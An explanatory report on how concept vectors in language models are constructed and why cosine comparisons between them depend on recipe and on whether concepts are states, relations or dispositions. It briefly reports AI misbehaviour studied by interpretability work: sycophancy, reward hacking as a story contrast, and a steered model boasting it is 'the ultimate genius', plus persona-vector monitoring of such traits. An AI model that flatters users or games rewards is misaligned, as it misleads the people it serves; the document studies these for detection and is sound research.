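# Comparing concept vectors in language models when their construction and logical type differ

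## What concept vectors are and why researchers compare them

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a named concept, such as fear, trust or honesty, inside a large language model. Researchers make one by running the model on texts that express the concept and texts that do not, recording the numbers the model computes internally, and taking the difference. Until recently they did this for a handful of concepts at a time. They now do it for hundreds and compare the vectors to find which concepts are close together in a model, which are opposite, and along which few dimensions the whole collection varies. A single formula gives the similarity of any two lists of equal length, but it is much less clear what the resulting number measures.

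### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes each layer as computing an update, partly from the other tokens' lists, and adding it to the token's list. After layer 20, the list is therefore the starting list plus twenty updates. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

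*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) uses Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 4,608 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions, where lengths and angles obey the same formulas. This space is the model's activation space at a given layer, and a concept vector is a direction in it.

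Researchers look for a concept in a direction rather than in a single one of the 4,608 numbers because single units of a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. Most work on concept vectors relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. On this view, pushing an activation along the direction brings more of the concept into the model's output, and the distance the activation already extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea is older than today's models. In word embeddings of the early 2010s, which assign one list of numbers to each word, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

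The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept in a network is a direction, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect the counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including the days of the week, which form a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version says that only some concepts are directions. It has plenty of supporting cases but is hard to refute, because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that the concept isn't one of those the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name one model, one place in it, one definition of the concept and one dataset.

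How a concept is defined can greatly affect how well a classifier reads it from a network's activations. In an example from the same survey, researchers used a linear classifier to try to read the state of the board from the activations of a small network trained on records of Othello games. Accuracy was only 62 to 75 percent when pieces were labeled black or white, but 99 percent when they were labeled "mine" or "yours".

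### Difference in means

A common way to find the direction for a concept is the difference in means:

vector = average activation on the concept's texts − average activation on the contrast texts

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, and a researcher wanted a vector for fear. Two texts expressing fear give activations (5, 4) and (7, 6), which average (6, 5). Two calm texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The vector for fear is (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3), and its length, by Pythagoras, is 5.

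Averaging removes what is peculiar to single texts. One story about fear has a dog in it and another has a staircase, but over a thousand stories such differences cancel. The systematic differences between the two sets remain. These include fear, but also anything else that the texts about fear have and the contrast texts lack.

The contrast may be an opposite, as here, or neutral text, or the average of many other concepts. The vector's recipe consists of this contrast, the texts, the layer, the token positions, the averaging method and any later cleaning. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) treat a vector as representing the pair of a concept and its opposite, rather than the concept alone. They note that the same label can yield different directions when it is set against different opposites.

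### Reading and steering

Reading means measuring how far a new activation extends along the vector. The researcher scales the vector to length 1, multiplies it with the activation entry by entry, and adds up the products. In the example, the scaled vector is (0.8, 0.6). A new text with activation (5, 5) scores 4 + 3 = 7, close to the frightened average of 7.8. A text at (1, 2) scores 2, a little below the calm average of 2.8. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used such readings to watch for unwanted character traits during conversations and training. On prompts that led to an evil response, the reading for "evil" rose before the response began.

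Researchers can also use a concept vector to steer a model, by adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it is writing. Adding half the fear vector to the text at (1, 2) moves it to (3, 3.5) and raises its score from 2 to 4.5. In one experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues, a user asked Qwen3-8B to argue that it was better than similar systems. The model called itself "the ultimate genius" when a vector for intellectual honesty was subtracted, but when the vector was added, it asked which systems the user meant and offered to describe its limitations.

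Neither use proves that a vector is *the* direction for its concept. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction. Steering is better evidence because it shows that the direction influences what the model writes, but Barez and colleagues point out that the added vector may shift several features at once. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) steered how far an assistant relies on user statements that it cannot check. They write that a steering effect alone would not establish that trust has a unique direction, or one that is geometrically separate from neighboring concepts. To learn whether two concepts are separate, researchers have to compare their vectors.

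### From single vectors to maps

Researchers compare concept vectors with three standard tools. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Clustering sorts a family of vectors (a set analyzed together) into groups whose members point in similar directions. Principal-component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which a family varies most and ranks them by how much of the variation each explains.

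The families have grown quickly:

- In 2025 Anthropic concentrated on three traits (evil, sycophancy and a propensity to make up facts) and ran further experiments on four more.
- In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell repeated the extraction on Gemma.
- Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles that a model can play, from editor to ghost.
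- Scherbakov and colleagues reached 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite.

Much of this growth happened because language models can generate text cheaply. They wrote the roughly two million stories used for the 1,036 pairs for about 48 cents a pair.

People draw broad conclusions from such maps. The leading axes among the emotion vectors run from unpleasant to pleasant and from low to high arousal, though the arousal axis is less stable in Hollowell's replication. Psychologists have long described human feeling by the same two axes, so people claim that the model's geometry of emotion mirrors the human one. Among the roles, the leading axis separates bards and ghosts from reviewers and consultants. In its summary of that work, Anthropic takes the recurrence of this axis in three models as a sign of something general about how language models organize characters.

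Researchers also compare concept vectors to judge whether two behaviors share a mechanism. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a vector for sycophancy, or insincere agreement, about facts with one for sycophancy about opinions. Their cosine was +0.84 in a Gemma model and −0.11 in a Llama model. The paper interprets these figures, together with steering results, as evidence that the two kinds of sycophancy have closely aligned representations in the Gemma model and less aligned ones in the Llama model.

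### A cosine of 0.6

The two concepts in that last comparison are at least closely related. A comparison could also involve three vectors built in different ways. A vector for *afraid* can be built from stories, using the average of all the emotions in a large set as the contrast, as in Hollowell's replication. For *A trusts B*, Lasnier and colleagues make A the assistant and B the user, and contrast a trusting reply with a distrustful one that answers the same request without relying on the user's word. They fitted their directions by optimization rather than averaging. A vector for *honest* can contrast a model's truthful answers with its deceptive ones, following the pattern of the persona vectors. The concepts also differ in kind, since fear is a passing state, trust is a relation between two parties, and honesty is a lasting disposition. If the vectors for trust and honesty had a cosine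 of 0.6, what would that mean?

A cosine of 0.6 between the trust and honesty vectors could mean that the concepts are similar in this model, perhaps because trusting someone and being honest appear in the same cooperative scenes in its training text. It could also mean that the vectors were constructed in similar ways. Both come from an assistant's replies, and the replies on the positive side may be, say, smoother and more agreeable in both cases. The same resemblance would then appear between any two concepts whose texts had that slant. The cosine alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If 60 percent of each vector's squared length lies in a shared component, and the remainders are perpendicular to each other, the cosine is exactly 0.6, whatever the shared component is.

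The way concept vectors are built can greatly affect how similar they look. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of 136 mathematical concepts in four models, built the vectors in several ways. With a single baseline corpus as the contrast for every concept, the average cosine between two concepts' vectors was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and even unrelated concepts looked nearly parallel. For the same concepts, the average cosine was 0.00 when the contrast was the average over all of them. Subtracting that average removes the component the vectors share, so the zero is a result of the method and not a finding about mathematics.

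Whether a cosine of 0.6 is high depends on the set of vectors being compared. Among Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors in Qwen3-8B, the warmth vector has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy and a median cosine of 0.163 with all the others, so 0.6 would be a marked resemblance in that set. Among the mathematical concepts with a single baseline, 0.6 would be below average.

The shared component may also fall between the two readings, with a meaning too general to reveal much about either concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that their vector for earning trust against breaking it has a cosine of 0.90 with the main axis of the whole family, which runs roughly from bad to good. Two contrasts that each set something good against something bad tend to resemble each other for that reason alone.

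A difference in construction can also lower a cosine. In the two-number model, the frightened texts average (6, 5) and the calm ones (2, 2), so the vector for fear is (4, 3). If another researcher uses the same frightened texts but subtracts the average of other emotions, say (6, 1), the vector for fear is (0, 4). The cosine between these two vectors for fear is (4 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, the same value that looked like a finding about trust and honesty.

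Published work does compare vectors across recipes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used two kinds of vector to reduce sycophancy. The targeted vector came from sycophantic and honest answers to A/B questions, with activations read at the final token of the prompt. The role vectors came from whole responses that a model gave while playing a role, minus its responses as the default assistant. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for roles involving doubt or scrutiny achieved 68 to 98 percent of the targeted vector's effect, yet their direction was "largely geometrically independent" of it. A model may have two separate ways of becoming less sycophantic, or a direction from one token before a multiple-choice answer and a direction from paragraphs of role-play may be at a wide angle whatever the concept.

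## How the construction of a vector fixes what it measures

The emotion, persona, role and concept–antagonist vectors described above come from four recipes. Each recipe affects every vector in its family, whatever concept the vector represents, and simple algebra shows how.

### Emotions from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues devised the emotion-vector recipe for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose activations outsiders cannot read, but anyone can check the steps in Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B.

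The texts are short stories. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve for every combination of 100 scenario topics and 171 emotion words, 205,200 in all. Each story had to convey its emotion without using the word for it. Hollowell read a sample of 300, judged that 298 clearly conveyed the emotion, and found that none used the word.

Hollowell then ran each story through Gemma, recorded the activations at layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and averaged them from the story's 50th token onward, by which point the emotion is usually clear. The average over an emotion's 1,200 stories is one point in activation space. As the contrast, Hollowell used the grand mean, which is the average of all 171 points, and subtracted it from each one. Every emotion has the same topics in the same numbers, so the topics' average contribution is the same for all emotions and the subtraction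 removes it.

The last step is cleaning. Hollowell ran 500 emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the principal components of their activations, and kept as many as it took to explain half of the variance. If p₁, p₂ and so on are these axes, each scaled to length 1, the cleaned vector is

v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

where v·p is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. In a model with two numbers per activation, if (1, 0) were the only such axis, a fear vector of (4, 3) would become (0, 3). On Gemma, cleaning removed 18 percent of the emotion vectors' variance.

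Exactly what the cleaning removed is uncertain. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, says that the main axes of variation in neutral text likely encode word frequency, length and formatting, but it did not measure what they encode. If neutral dialogues also vary in warmth, for example, the cleaning removes some warmth from every emotion vector. The follow-up computed the axes separately from each model's activations, so the cleaning can differ somewhat between models even when the stories and dialogues are the same.

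### Personas and roles from replies

The model under study writes the texts used to construct its persona vectors. Anthropic's pipeline takes a trait's name and description and automatically generates prompts that elicit opposing behaviors. Two later studies describe in detail how they applied this method.

*Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions for each trait. The model answered each question twice, once under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that encourages the trait and once under one that elicits its opposite. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies, and the paper kept only those with at least 50 points out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The vector is the average activation over the tokens of the remaining positive replies minus the same average for the negative ones, taken at about half the model's depth. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026)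 made a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B in much the same way, but kept a question only if the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the other reply scored below 50. It also took the vector from deeper in the model, at layer 20 of 28.

Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so most of the subject matter cancels out, but other differences between the sets remain and can enter the vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on automating the choice of contrast texts, lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing among these differences.

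*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the example of a difference-in-means vector for sycophancy in the open model OLMo 3. The researchers had a language model describe the tokens with the highest readings on the vector, without telling it what the vector was for. Most descriptions were about formatting and sentence boundaries. They mentioned agreement or stance only in the first eight layers, where the vector responded to the opening words of the replies used to build it. The vector could still steer the model, but this did not show that its readings measured sycophancy.

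Lu and colleagues also worked from replies, but their role vectors start as averages rather than differences. For each of 275 roles, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. GPT-4.1-mini sorted these into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identifies as an AI) and none. If at least ten replies showed full role-play, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in those replies to get a role vector. Partial role-play could give a separate vector, so the 275 roles yielded between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model. They subtracted the mean of the role vectors only later, before running a principal-component analysis.

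They built their Assistant axis separately. They recorded another 1,200 replies to the same questions, with no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the mean of all the full role-play vectors from this default average, so the axis runs from the average role to the default Assistant.

### Pairs of stories with a shared setup

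Scherbakov and colleagues also use stories, but they pair each concept with a named opposing concept. Their dataset, Feature Stories, has 1,036 such pairs in 148 classes, including attachment styles and debugging. The only human input is a sentence or two of guidance per pair. For *genuine goal pursuit* against *reward hacking*, the guidance describes one agent who works earnestly toward the objective and another who exploits the reward system for credit.

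A language model writes a setup with a protagonist and some constraints, then writes two stories from it, one for the concept and one for its antagonist. Five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models make 1,000 stories for each. In the standard version, each story appears as an assistant's reply to a request for a short story. Scherbakov and colleagues skip the first 50 tokens of each story, average the activations over the rest, and subtract the antagonist's average from the concept's average at every layer. They have no cleaning step and rely on the shared setup to keep cast, setting and plot the same in both stories.

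### Which tokens

All four recipes average activations over most or all of a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the activation at a single token. It asks a model to talk about a word, such as "dust" or "secrecy", and takes the activation at the colon just before the model's answer.

Whether a vector is built from the activations at each text's last token or from averages over all its tokens affects what the vector measures, as *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* shows for mathematics. The study computed how often a text about a concept scores higher on that concept's vector than a text about something else, where 0.5 is chance. The result was between 0.72 and 0.79 through most of the layers with last-token activations, and 0.95 to 0.97 with averages over all tokens. But the averages already reached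 0.90 on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, whereas the last token's embedding was at chance. Much of what an average over a whole text captures is therefore which words the text contains.

### What each contrast does

Let μᵢ be the average activation on the texts for concept i, and let m be the grand mean of all n concepts.

**Measured from the grand mean**, a concept's vector is gᵢ = μᵢ − m. The n vectors add up to zero, because the μᵢ add up to n times m. The dot product of this sum with itself is therefore also zero. Written out, it consists of the n squared lengths and the n(n − 1) dot products between different vectors. If every vector has length 1, the squared lengths add up to n, so the dot products, which are now cosines, add up to −n. Their average is

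−n / (n(n − 1)) = −1/(n − 1).

For 171 centered emotion vectors of equal length, the average pairwise cosine is −0.006, which is negligible. For five traits it is −0.25, so we learn nothing about the traits from finding that they are mildly opposed on average after centering. With two concepts it is −1, and the vectors are exact opposites even if the concepts are near-synonyms. When lengths differ, the identity still holds for dot products, but the average cosine can differ from these values. Cleaning removes the same axes from every vector, so the vectors still sum to zero.

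Subtracting the grand mean also makes each vector depend on which other concepts are in the list. Adding one concept to a list of n moves the grand mean m by (μ_new − m)/(n + 1), and every existing vector shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. In a family of five, that shift is a sixth of the distance between the new concept's mean and the old grand mean. In a family of 171 it is only 1/172 of that distance, but adding fifty emotions of one kind can still shift every vector noticeably.

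**Measured from one outside baseline** b, the vector is

μᵢ − b = gᵢ + (m − b).

Every vector contains the same offset m − b, the step from the baseline to the middle of the family. The introspection study builds its vectors this way, subtracting the average activation for 100 baseline words from the activation for each of its 50 concept words. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for concrete nouns, but for abstract concepts such as betrayal it subtracts the average activation for 20 sentences about a contrasting concept. Its vectors for dust and betrayal therefore differ in what was subtracted as well as in meaning.

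The offset can be larger than the part that is specific to a concept. In the study of mathematical concepts, the step from non-mathematical text to generic mathematics was 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the typical step from generic mathematics to one concept. Even a mathematical baseline left an offset. A lens that estimates which words a direction makes more likely showed that the vectors' shared component promoted "Moreover", "Thus" and "Hence". When the researchers added such vectors at high strength, 94 percent of the words the model wrote were connectives. The concept texts evidently sounded more like derivations than the baseline did. Projecting out the direction from non-mathematical to mathematical text removed only part of the overlap between the vectors, so removing one known difference may leave others.

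Lu and colleagues' axis is an offset of this kind. Call the default Assistant's average d, so that the axis is A = d − m. A role measured from the default Assistant, as in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, is then

μᵢ − d = (μᵢ − m) − A.

Each such vector is the sum of what distinguishes the role from other roles and one full step away from the Assistant. That step is the same for different roles, such as a skeptic and a pirate.

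Subtracting a common reference changes the cosine between two concept vectors but not the distance between them, because their difference is μᵢ − μⱼ whether the researcher subtracted m, b, d or nothing.

A vector **measured from a named opposite** has its own reference, the opposite's average μᵢ′, so the vector is μᵢ − μᵢ′. Swapping the two poles reverses the vector and changes the sign of its cosine with every other vector. Whether honesty and trust appear similar or opposed can therefore depend on which pole someone listed first.

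The direction of a concept vector depends on which opposite is used to construct it. Suppose each of a model's activations has two numbers, the first tracking pleasantness and the second tension, and calm texts average (2, −2). If the opposite is anxious texts, which average (−2, 2), subtracting their average gives (4, −4) as the vector for calm. If the opposite is excited texts, which average (3, 3), the vector is (−1, −5). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.55.

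A concept's opposite also differs from its absence. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* that "This film is wonderful" contrasts with "This film is awful" in one way and with "This film lasts two hours" in another. They built vectors from both kinds of contrast for sentiment, politics and depression in five models and added them to activations at the same strength setting. A fixed classifier then scored how clearly texts from the positive pole belonged to that pole. The vectors built from opposites raised this score by 0.29 standard units on average, and those built from neutral text raised it by 0.06. The classifier had learned to tell the two poles apart, which favors the vectors built from opposites, but the gap shows that the two kinds of vector are not interchangeable.

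### Grand mean or named opposite

Scherbakov and colleagues use the example of *calm* to justify taking pairs of concepts, rather than single concepts, as their unit. Most of the other emotions in a large set are negative, so a vector for calm measured from their mean largely follows the axis from negative to positive feeling rather than the specific contrast between calm and anxious. The vector's interpretation also changes when the set changes.

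In the two-number model, if most emotions in the set are unpleasant and the grand mean is (−2, 0), the vector for calm is (4, −2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the pleasantness axis. If a researcher adds pleasant emotions until the grand mean is (1, 0), the vector becomes (1, −2) and the cosine falls to 0.45, although the texts about calm have not changed. The calm–anxious vector is (4, −4) in both cases.

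The vector for calm against anxious has a cosine of 0.71 with the pleasantness axis, because being calm is more pleasant than being anxious. Naming an opposite fixes what a concept is compared with, but it does not remove the general axis from bad to good. For example, Scherbakov and colleagues' pair for earning trust against breaking it lies close to that axis.

They also object that a vector may absorb differences in topic, register and narrative, because the stories for different emotions come from separate requests. Projecting out neutral components reduces this but does not eliminate it. The objection is weaker for topic, at least in Hollowell's corpus, which uses the same 100 topics for every emotion, but it holds for register and narrative. If stories about grief are slower and more literary than stories about irritation, balancing topics will not remove the difference. Giving the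 stories a shared setup may not remove it either, because a story of cruelty can still differ in style from a story of compassion with the same cast.

The main argument for subtracting an overall mean is that many concepts have no opposite. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted vectors for story genres and for functions such as naming a country's capital. Neither fantasy nor the capital function has an obvious counterpart to subtract. They describe each activation x as

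x = αf + b + v,

where f is the direction they want, α its strength in that text, b an offset common to all of the model's activations, and v whatever is peculiar to the text. Averaging over many texts cancels v and leaves αf + b. Subtracting the average over a sample of training text, which approximates b, leaves αf.

Without the subtraction, the offset hid the differences between genres. In GPT-2 XL, the five words closest to the average activation were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the subtraction, the closest words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, and "victorious" for sports. For functions, the subtraction raised accuracy on six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 percent at one layer of GPT-J-6B, though it did not help at every layer. The subtracted mean is an outside baseline. Subtracting it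 removes what all activations have in common, but not what the texts of a family share, such as being stories. Subtracting the family's own grand mean removes both.

The emotion list has the same difficulty as the genres, because some of its emotions, such as *perplexed* and *exasperated*, have no obvious opposite. Some antagonists in Feature Stories are also alternatives rather than opposites. For example, *exact closed-form solution* is paired with *approximate numerical estimation*.

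Named opposites also complicate comparison. For two pairs with averages a, a′ and b, b′, the dot product of the vectors is

(a − a′)·(b − b′) = a·b + a′·b′ − a·b′ − a′·b.

When two vectors each contrast a concept with its opposite, the similarity between the opposites affects the comparison as much as the similarity between the concepts. A vector for trust against betrayal can resemble a vector for honesty against deception because stories of betrayal often involve deception, even if the trusting and the honest characters have little in common.

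A named opposite is better for finding out whether a model is solving a task or gaming it, since those are the two cases to tell apart. For a map of many concepts, the grand mean gives them all the same reference, but that reference depends on which concepts are on the list. Scherbakov and colleagues have released their stories, so anyone can average the activations for each pole and compute both contrasts from the same texts.

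### Probe weights and differences in means

Another way to get a direction is to train a linear probe and use its weights as the vector. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe learns from all the training activations and may separate the two classes better than the line between their averages. On the same data, the probe's direction can also be quite different from that line's.

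Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers. The first is the concept's signal minus noise, and the second is the noise alone. The signal is 4 in texts with the concept and 0 in the others, and the noise is 1 or −1. The texts with the concept give (3, 1) and (5, −1), and the others give (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The difference in means is (4, 0), which gives the second number zero weight. The best weights are (1, 1), because adding the two numbers cancels the noise and gives exactly 4 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, uses an example of this form to warn against reading such weights as a sign that both measurements relate to the outcome.

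Haufe and colleagues described the problem for brain recordings in 2014. They called the weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, and used the term pattern for how the signal appears in them. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the measurements vary together, gives the pattern. In the example, the first number has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1. The pattern is therefore (5 × 1 − 1 × 1, −1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = (4, 0), the same as the difference in means.

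The gap can be much wider in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 probes on activations from step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying an activation into a prompt without reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine between pattern and difference in means was 0.99 in both models, but the median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also depended more than the difference in means on which questions were in the training data. Across five overlapping training sets, the two least similar versions of a probe's weights had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

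*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) built each direction twice, from separate halves of the topics, and found the same ranking. In one model, with English texts and last-token activations, agreement between the two versions was 0.86 for differences in means and 0.52 for probe weights. The ranking may depend on the layer and on the probe's settings.

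Canceling noise helps probes detect a concept. But it makes a probe's direction depend on the noise in its training data as well as on the concept, so two probes for related concepts can point in different directions merely because their training texts had different noise. The same caution applies to comparing a trust direction fitted by optimization with a fear vector made by averaging.

The table lists the recipes with the part that each puts into all its vectors, apart from the concept itself.

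| Recipe | Texts and tokens | Layer | Contrast | Cleaning | Part in every vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (Hollowell) | Claude's stories, from token 50 | two-thirds depth | grand mean of 171 emotions | removal of neutral-dialogue axes | minus the average of the list, which depends on the mix of emotions |
| Personas (*Persona Matters*) | the model's replies, all reply tokens | about half depth | replies under the opposed system prompt | judge's filter | effects of following one kind of instruction rather than the other, including tone and length |
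| Roles (Lu and colleagues) | role-played replies, all reply tokens | middle | none at first; mean of the roles before principal-component analysis | judge's filter | the average role-played reply, until centering removes it |
| Roles measured from the default Assistant | role-played and default replies | same for both | default Assistant | varies | the Assistant axis, reversed |
| Concept–antagonist pairs (Scherbakov and colleagues) | paired stories with a shared setup, after 50 tokens | every layer | named antagonist | none | minus its own antagonist, and often a step from bad to good |
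| One outside baseline | varies; often a single token | varies | one fixed set of texts or words | usually none | the offset from the baseline to the middle of the family |
| Probe weights | any two labeled sets | varies | the other set | none | weights that cancel noise in the training data |

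## States, relations and dispositions as different kinds of concept

A researcher could remove differences in construction by using the same method for every concept. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for their 1,036 pairs, which include emotional opposites, the poles of the Big Five personality traits, and pairs about trust and betrayal. But the concepts still differ in kind, and texts that specify a state such as fear well enough can fail to specify a relation such as trust or a disposition such as honesty.

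### Logical form

"Katherine is afraid" is about one person at one time. She may be afraid at noon and calm by one o'clock. In logic, *afraid* is a one-place predicate because it needs only one name to make a complete statement.

"Katherine trusts Alice" needs two names, and their order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relations defines a relation as symmetric if, whenever x bears it to y, y also bears it to x, and as non-symmetric otherwise. "Is a colleague of" is symmetric, while "trusts" is non-symmetric because Katherine can trust Alice without Alice trusting her. Most philosophers who write about trust add a third place for a task, as in "Katherine trusts Alice to review the code". Faulkner argues that the forms with fewer places, "Katherine trusts Alice" and "Katherine is trusting", are the fundamental ones.

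"Katherine is honest" has the same grammar as "Katherine is afraid", but whether it is true depends on what she would do. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. A glass can therefore be fragile even if no one ever strikes it.

This analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material is fragile, but it would survive a blow. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if you struck it within earshot of someone who hates the sound, that person would tear it apart. Similar cases arise for people's dispositions, such as honesty. A doctor who has promised confidentiality may give an evasive answer and still be honest, and a swindler may tell the truth for months to win a victim's confidence without being honest.

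Some philosophers defend the analysis by making the condition more specific, so that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck *without packing*. Alan Hájek objects in *Minkish dispositions* that a thing can have a disposition and still might not display it when the right condition occurs. That seems true of character, since an honest person may occasionally lie.

Words like *fragile* and *honest* also don't specify the condition or the behavior, so anyone who builds a dataset for honesty has to supply both. If one researcher asked a model about its own mistakes and another had it play a salesman selling a faulty car, they would be studying two different dispositions, even though both are called honesty.

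### Words that cross the kinds

Many words can express more than one kind of concept. *Anxious* can describe how someone feels before an exam or how someone tends to feel. *Trusting* can describe a person's character or an attitude toward one friend. *Loving* can describe a gesture, a bond with one person, or a temperament.

Kruse (2022), in *Spontaneous State Inferences*, asked 55 people to rate German adjectives on a scale from −100 for a stable trait to +100 for a passing state. *Honest* averaged −69, *sad* +57 and *in love* +62. *Anxious* averaged −8 and *jealous* −0.5, but raters disagreed widely about both, with standard deviations of 46 and 54 points. A language model writing a thousand stories about anxious people may likewise treat anxiety as a trait in some stories and a passing state in others.

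Different wordings of the same event can also express different kinds of concept. *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons* (Semin and Fiedler, 1988) ranks the words people use for one another by abstractness, from descriptive action verbs through interpretive action verbs and state verbs to adjectives. For example, a writer could say that Katherine *hands* Alice her password, *relies* on her, *trusts* her, or is *trusting*, moving from a description of Katherine's act to one of her character.

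The psychologist Bram Fridhandler argued in 1986 that the distinction between states and traits combines four separate contrasts. States are typically short, continuous while they last, fairly concrete, and due to the situation, whereas traits are typically lasting, appear only when something provokes them, have to be inferred, and are due to the person. A condition can have features of both, as when a depression lasts for a year, like a trait, but is present the whole time, like a state.

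Even questionnaires designed to separate states from traits do so imperfectly. *Do state and trait measures measure states and traits?* tested widely used scales for anxiety and anger on 310 people caring for older adults. Both the state scales and the trait scales measured a mixture of the two, although the state scales measured more of what varied over time.

Whole trait theory, from psychology, gives one reason to expect this mixture. As *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* describes the theory, a personality state has the same content as the corresponding trait but lasts for a shorter time. If language models worked this way, a single direction could represent both honest acts and honest people. The disposition would then be the distribution of someone's readings on that direction across many situations, which no single text could show.

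### The texts that each kind needs

To isolate a state, a researcher needs texts about the same sort of person in and out of it. For anxiety, this takes four sets of stories. Let a be the average activation for nervous people who are panicking, b for nervous people at rest, c for steady people who are panicking, and d for steady people at rest. Then

state vector = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

disposition vector = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)]

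If a corpus describes only panicking nervous people and resting steady people, the difference between the two groups is a − d, which is the sum of the state vector and the disposition vector, so the two vectors can't be separated using that corpus alone.

To capture a relation, the texts must include versions with the roles swapped. Suppose the average activation is T + R for stories in which Katherine trusts Alice and T − R for stories in which Alice trusts Katherine, where T stands for the trusting scene and R for who is on which side. Let the stories about distrust average D + R and D − R. The usual contrast between trust and distrust is then

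(T + R) − (D + R) = T − D

when Katherine does the trusting, and

(T − R) − (D − R) = T − D

when Alice does. The two vectors are identical. Keeping the same people in the same roles on both sides of the contrast is good experimental practice, but it removes the direction of the relation. If roles have a different effect in stories of trust than in stories of distrust, some of the direction survives, but only that difference.

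Subtracting the swapped stories instead gives (T + R) − (T − R) = 2R, which does depend on who trusts whom but may also depend on who is the subject of the sentence. The researcher needs the same subtraction for another relation, such as Katherine phoning Alice and Alice phoning Katherine, to find out which part is specific to trust.

To capture a disposition, the texts must follow one person through several situations, giving evidence of the disposition before those in which it doesn't show. For example, one version of a story might begin with Katherine returning a lost wallet and the other with her keeping it, and both might continue with the same paragraph about buying bread. If the researcher averages activations over the bread paragraph alone, any difference between the versions must come from information that the model carries forward from the opening. That information could still be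 about mood or topic rather than the disposition, so the openings should vary widely.

Existing story corpora mostly supply single episodes for all three kinds of concept. In Scherbakov and colleagues' dataset, for example, a protagonist faces one situation and acts in one of two ways. In Kruse's experiments, people who read a sentence about someone's behavior spontaneously inferred both a passing state and a lasting trait. A model's average over such texts may also contain both. Vectors for fear, trust and honesty may then each represent texts in which the concept is displayed. They would be comparable as displays, and a high cosine between trust and honesty would mean that trusting scenes resemble honest scenes, but it would not imply that honest people are trusting.

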